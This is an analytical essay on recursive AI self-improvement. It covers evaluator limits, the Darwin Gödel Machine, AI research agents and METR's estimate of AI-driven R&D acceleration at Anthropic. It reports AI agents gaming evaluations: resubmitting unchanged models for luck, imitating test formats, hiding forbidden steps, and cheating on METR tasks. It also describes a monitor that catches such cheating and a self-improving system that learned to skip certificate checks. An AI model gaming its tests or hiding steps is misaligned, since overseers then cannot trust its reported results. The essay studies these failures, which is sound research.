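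Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical tools are old. For a single candidate, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can answer non-trivial questions about the behaviour of all other programs. They also stress that it is a worst-case result. It doesn't establish how often an ordinary test would misjudge an ordinary change, and a loop can keep improving if its evaluator's error rate stays below break-even. But q resembles a real danger, because an AI that can predict its evaluator may propose changes designed to pass the evaluation, whether or not they help.

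### Limits that restore a guarantee

Three limits on the task make a reliable gate possible again:

- Each candidate has a fixed amount of time to run.
- The gate considers only a fixed number of candidates.
- The proposer has a fixed amount of time to produce each one.

The gate can then run every candidate and choose one that scores higher within the time allowed. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole selection process to find out what the gate will decide. If the gate gives each of 100 candidates a minute, that process could take well over an hour. q would run out of time before it produced any output, so it would score 0.

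But this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how a system can get worse while its score rises in every round. A system might answer ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test. Each update could then make it fast enough on one task and make it fail another completely.

| Round | Correct in time (test score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Tasks it can really do |
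|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the test score. After five rounds, the system can do only half of what it could do at the start, even though nobody has cheated and the gate has followed its rule correctly. A longer test would have revealed the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend a short time limit in most rounds and an occasional longer one. They leave open how fast the losses could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

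Lu likewise argues that a successor's higher test score is not enough to show that it will do better in use. He suggests comparing the old and new systems on fresh tests and requiring the new one to win by a margin large enough to cover the difference between testing and real use. The size of that margin has to be justified by something other than the test scores.

### Tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding tests to decide which changes to accept. Zhang and colleagues report that its score rose from 20% to 50% on software repair problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. In both experiments, it did better than a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. The changes it found included better tools for editing code, better handling of long inputs, and a way for agents to review one another's work.

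Testing is expensive, so the system first gives each new agent ten tasks and generally gives more only to agents that seem strong. Scores on ten tasks are unreliable. An agent that can solve 40% of such tasks has about a 1 in 6 chance of solving two or fewer out of ten, and one that can solve 20% has about a 1 in 8 chance of solving at least four. The archive helps because an agent with an unlucky score can still become a parent later.

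Zhang and colleagues also found that the new features helped with other language models, tests and tasks. This is better evidence of real improvement than the test scores, because a change that only exploited quirks of one test would be unlikely to help elsewhere.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar process to improve algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication. Some of these could help developers build better AI, although in each case the system improves an algorithm, not itself.

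*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that uses the same method and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the comparison is imprecise, but it shows that such results don't depend on Google's software.

A good evaluator can take far longer to create than to run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They often found problems only after seeing some results. AlphaEvolve automates the search for solutions, but people in these projects still had to work out what counted as a valid solution.

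### Open-ended research

Nobody can write an evaluator in advance for much of AI research, because researchers have to decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with "shadow evaluations". These used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables have changed in character.

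Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for computer chips to run experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded each agent's paper from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, and rejected both.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems they met, but they were much worse at judging ideas. They began with hypotheses like the authors' own, then dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the original authors called "proof by example". Any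 of the abandoned ideas may have been a real improvement.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One reviewer saw only the finished paper and did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not rethink their approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer.

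Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI judges to train AI systems to do better research. But they acknowledge that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. Testing whether the reviewer recognises quality would require giving it good papers too.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. A further run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result is evidence about mid-2026 systems rather than a lasting limit.

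Human judgment is not a very consistent standard either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A self-improvement loop that relied on such reviews would need several for each idea, which would slow each cycle.

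### Research with measurable goals

AI agents have done much better when researchers could specify in advance how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

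For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five tests, whose questions it never saw. For each test, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then combined the fractions using a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method could not succeed by doing well on some tests and making no progress on another.

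The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues kept one further test secret from the agents, and on this test the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Methods they selected for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, when agents could optimise only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

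The agents reduced all ten problems but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues give figures for two runs on sycophancy, in which the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore have been luck. Most of the study's researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

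A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In other cases, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to hide steps that the rules forbade. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its task, and none became the reported result. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The agents and the AI that confirmed each case both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots.

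In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A less capable system thus measurably improved a more capable one, though this did not solve the problem of successor trust. The improvement was possible because people had decided what the audit should measure and the audit could run automatically.

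Chen and colleagues expect it to become harder to tell real improvements from apparent ones. Nobody has written tests for dangerous behaviours that are still unknown, and some failures may appear only when an AI works for days. Checking for such failures would take longer, so they suggest that safety might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### When the evaluator is wrong

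Even a widely used test can have serious faults. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment took its software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which Zhang and colleagues chose because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve, about 28% of the set. At least 59.4% of those 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

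Flawed tests make a self-improvement loop miss improvements, because they give a better agent no credit for problems it has solved. If the model saw a problem in training, the loop can also accept a false improvement, because a change that helps the model recall the old answer looks like a gain in skill. Neither fault fully explains the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise in score. All its agents faced the same tests and used the same unchanged language model, so the first agent had the same memorised answers available as the last. But later agents may have been better at recalling those answers, so results on new problems are more convincing.

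Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate is higher if attempts in which the model cheated count as successes, and lower if they count as failures. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, or over four doublings. Anyone using these figures to judge whether progress was accelerating could reach opposite conclusions depending on the scoring rule.

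Such problems are more serious when test results determine which changes a system keeps. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scores a self-improvement loop uses to accept changes can rise while an outside measure of correctness falls. If a system can also change how it is evaluated, its scores may rise only because the test has become easier. A separate test that the system cannot change would reveal this, if that test is sound.

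### Keeping what has been gained

A self-improvement loop can select good improvements and still lose earlier abilities. The best-known example is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse, and uncommon material tended to disappear first. When they kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller.

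Rare material can be lost by chance. Suppose one text in 100 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 100 texts produced by the previous one. There is about a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about it, and later models will not recover the knowledge unless someone adds new data.

Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse if developers added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten generations. If the data accumulate, the error is only about 1.55 times as large by then and never exceeds about 1.64 times. Model collapse therefore results from discarding real data and is not an unavoidable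 effect of training on AI output.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this. About 74% of the agents' methods used text that the target model had written, yet the best ones improved its behaviour on tests the agents had never seen. Those methods also used rules to label the text, and the evaluator discarded any method that clearly harmed the model's abilities. But each method ran for only one round of training, so the results don't show what would happen over many generations.

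More recent systems can also retain harmful changes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that can revise both the agent doing the tasks and its own method of improvement. Researchers gave it practice tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority had vouched for. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, and they kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

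A clean test did not remove the fault, presumably because ignoring certificates did not lower the score. Rollback would help only if someone noticed the fault and still had a version from before the instruction was added. Retaining too much can also cause problems without tampering. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a system performed worse as its collection of stored skills grew, because the right skill became harder to find.

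### The claim that every loop plateaus

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that self-improvement has failed every experiment designed to test it, with each producing "modest gains over one or two cycles followed by rapid plateauing".

Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine contradict this. In May 2025, about six months before El Louadi wrote, Zhang and colleagues reported that it had continued to improve over 80 rounds. His claim covers every experiment, so a single loop that kept improving for more than two cycles is enough to refute it. Chen and colleagues later found that scores for all ten behaviours rose steadily over many attempts, but this is weaker evidence against him because the agents were improving other models, not themselves.

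El Louadi's own example does not fit the claim well. He notes that gains in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models level off after two to four additional steps of reasoning. But extra reasoning does not permanently change the model, so this is not a cycle of self-improvement.

His other evidence is also weak. One of his charts shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of computing power, not from test results, using a formula in which performance improves smoothly as computing increases. The line would have been smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself. Another chart shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. MMLU has a maximum score of 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach it.

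El Louadi has better support for his claim that nobody has demonstrated "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". In the experiments that worked best, people chose the goal and supplied the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine could change only part of itself, and we can't tell from 80 rounds whether its progress would have levelled off later. Some newer systems can change more of themselves. Hyperagents can edit its own improvement procedure, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. But a system that can change more of itself needs a better evaluator, and researchers have not yet shown that such a system can also improve the evaluator reliably.

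## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Experiments with self-improving agents last hours or days and use tasks that people choose. To find out whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole, someone has to measure progress inside a company that does the research. METR did this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

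### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

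*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, measures of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how good they were.

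Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's change of mind counts slightly in the report's favour.

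### Measuring progress with an index

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Anthropic's version also covers unreleased models. On the original index, Epoch AI, the research group that designed it, scores the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the October 2024 update at 134.3.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and estimated the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

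The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The uncertainty in a score can be large. For example, Epoch AI's range for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 129.9 to 138.7, a spread equal to about seven months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate.

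One of those assumptions is about how task difficulty varies within a test. Suppose most tasks are of middling difficulty and a few are very hard. A model that goes from 95% to 98% must then solve some of the hardest tasks, so under one common formula this counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. If difficulty is instead spread evenly, going from 95% to 98% counts only about an eighth as much as going from 50% to 73%. Recent models score near the top of many tests, so the assumption strongly affects how fast they appear to improve. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing it, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

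The estimate also falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the study's important limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

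METR's figure is higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them. If each shares an underlying model with its public counterpart, METR has fewer independent measurements than its graph suggests.

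The index also covers only tasks whose answers someone can check. The agents in the shadow evaluations fixed technical problems well but judged research ideas badly, so the index could rise rapidly while research judgment improves much more slowly. METR acknowledges that it may be overestimating the acceleration for this reason. It says it could also be underestimating the acceleration, because growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

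### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's speed of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

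METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, so it seems to have begun before AI was its main cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. Compute grew before and after October 2025, but growth by the same factor each year would have added about the same number of points each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7 times the training compute adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. If Anthropic's index works on a similar scale, compute could explain an extra 14 points a year only if its annual growth factor had become about eight times larger, for example 36 instead of 4.5. METR saw the real figures and concluded that no such increase had occurred.

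This answers only part of the objection that Anthropic's spending also grew. The company can also make progress by paying for more researchers, better data and more experiments. METR's 80% figure depends on how much these contributed, and outsiders can't check that.

AI contributes mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that AI can't yet make major advances in the central stages of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could soon change. For now, the process is weak recursion in Ball's sense.

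Staff surveys suggest a much larger speedup. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People voted with emoji and little thought, and even an accurate answer about one person's work would not show how much faster the whole company works, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

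METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in a May review of an earlier risk report, finding that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Direct experiments have not given a clear answer either. In an update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reports that AI made tasks take 19% longer in early 2025. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did then, but its newer data are poor because it cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which seems to have affected who took part, and because it couldn't reliably time developers who used several AI agents at once.

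METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute will soon hold up AI research. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment.

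### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence. It wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

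Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified it by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is plausible, but it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders most need.

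Readers can therefore examine the rise in the index but not most of METR's reasons for attributing it to AI. thezvi thinks METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The investigation also showed how Anthropic's public and private estimates can differ. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a risk report published in August, said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of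 Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November report that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

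### The companies' own figures

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that each of its engineers was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Its *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code would affect research output. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, he found that researchers' output more than doubled in every model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. As a simple example of such a calculation, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else held fixed, eight times the code gives twice the research. If AI writes code so wordy that each line is worth only half as much, output rises to only about 1.6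 times its earlier level.

Anthropic had also reported that AI made its engineers about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues used this figure to estimate the strength of the loop. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the figure would mean that having AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having no AI but getting four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour that passed. The essay considers this very unlikely.

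In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research was automated. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in Claude's judgment could affect both the work and the measurement. According to thezvi, Anthropic also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks.

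Anthropic's estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 and METR's estimate of 1.9 cover different sets of models, and the first is only a lower limit. The three estimates therefore don't form a trend or show that Anthropic sped up further between September and November.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

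Both companies benefit financially if investors believe that their AI is speeding up its own development. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. When METR's report appeared, Anthropic was planning to hold the sale later in November. But companies can also have a reason to report a smaller speed-up. METR judged that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, and a higher figure would have brought the company closer to its own safety threshold. METR takes no money from the companies but depends on them for access.

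### Other explanations for the change

Anthropic's progress may have sped up for reasons that won't recur. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, after OpenAI started to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's scores then rose at a roughly constant rate, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from the same training method a year later, and notes that the pace of progress in the best available AI has not doubled twice, to four times the original pace.

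This objection is strong because it explains the timing and Anthropic's change is visible in its public models. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, and METR's worry that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The objection doesn't explain why people inside the company say AI now lets researchers run many more experiments. If the effect of the new training method was fading in 2026 while the effect of AI assistance was growing, Anthropic's overall speed could have stayed about the same.

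Another possibility is that Anthropic made one unusually large model. Before METR's report, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it might be about five times as large. If it also took five times the training compute, the conversion used by Cunningham and colleagues would give it about 10 extra points, or eight months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. A company can't repeat such a jump every few months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested that the gain might be temporary, and that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal tests.

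Scores kept rising quickly with the later unreleased models, which makes a single jump less plausible. dprkay accepts this but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matches the data well. That would mean Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

AI progress has looked less impressive on real research tasks than on tests. In a September essay, Naam interpreted OpenAI's data on such tasks as flat. His later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. This length grew from June to October, but far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. Naam argues that test designers favour tasks with clear answers because a computer can grade them, whereas real work is messier. His data come mainly from OpenAI, so they don't contradict METR's measurement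 of Anthropic, but they are a reason to doubt that twice the progress on tests means twice the progress on research.

### A faster rate and a rising rate

The positive-feedback premise requires more than a single increase in speed. The table below uses a hypothetical company that gains 15 index points a year before it uses AI in its research. It shows the company's yearly gains afterwards if AI has no effect on its speed, doubles it once, or doubles it every year.

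| Year | No speed-up | One doubling | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 450 |

With one doubling, the company reaches every later level in half the time. This could leave governments and safety researchers with much less time to prepare, but the gains in year 4 come no faster than those in year 1. The premise requires each gain to make further gains come faster, as in the last column. The two columns are identical in the first year, and METR had only about a year of data after the change.

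A constant rate of gain on the index is exponential growth when capability is measured in equivalent training compute. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, 15 points are worth about ten times as much training compute, and 30 points about a hundred times. On this measure, a single doubling of speed raises the constant k in the simple growth model but leaves the returns exponent r at 1. A runaway requires r to be greater than 1, so that the rate on the index keeps rising as AI improves.

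AI assistance could easily double the speed of research once and then do little more. Suppose an experiment takes two days to implement and two days to run. If AI cuts implementation to a quarter of a day, the experiment takes 2.25 days instead of four, and the team works about 1.8 times as fast. If the next AI implements experiments instantly, the team is still only twice as fast as at the start, because each experiment takes two days to run. Any further increase has to come from shorter runs or a better choice of experiments.

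There is some evidence that AI can shorten the runs too. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But this is one test on code that left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic's training as a whole did not become 52 times as fast.

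The effect of automation could also grow as it spreads. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 75% four times, and at 90% ten times. Todd, as quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly have almost taken it over by the end of that year. On that path, research would keep speeding up for a time. But the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first, and work that Claude "leads" still takes time and human supervision.

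METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, citing signs that some growth rates have recently risen again and the possibility that AI will take over more research tasks. thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI improving itself without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes a rising rate, which METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't establish.

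Earlier data give limited support to either view. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Two straight lines, the second steeper, fitted best, but some curves that keep accelerating also did well. OpenAI's record since 2024 looks more like one doubling than the first of a series.

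A second investigation like METR's would be more informative than the first. If Anthropic gained about 30 points between October 2026 and October 2027, it would have kept its new speed. A gain of 60 points would mean its speed had doubled again, and METR would then have to find out how much of the increase came from hiring and extra compute.
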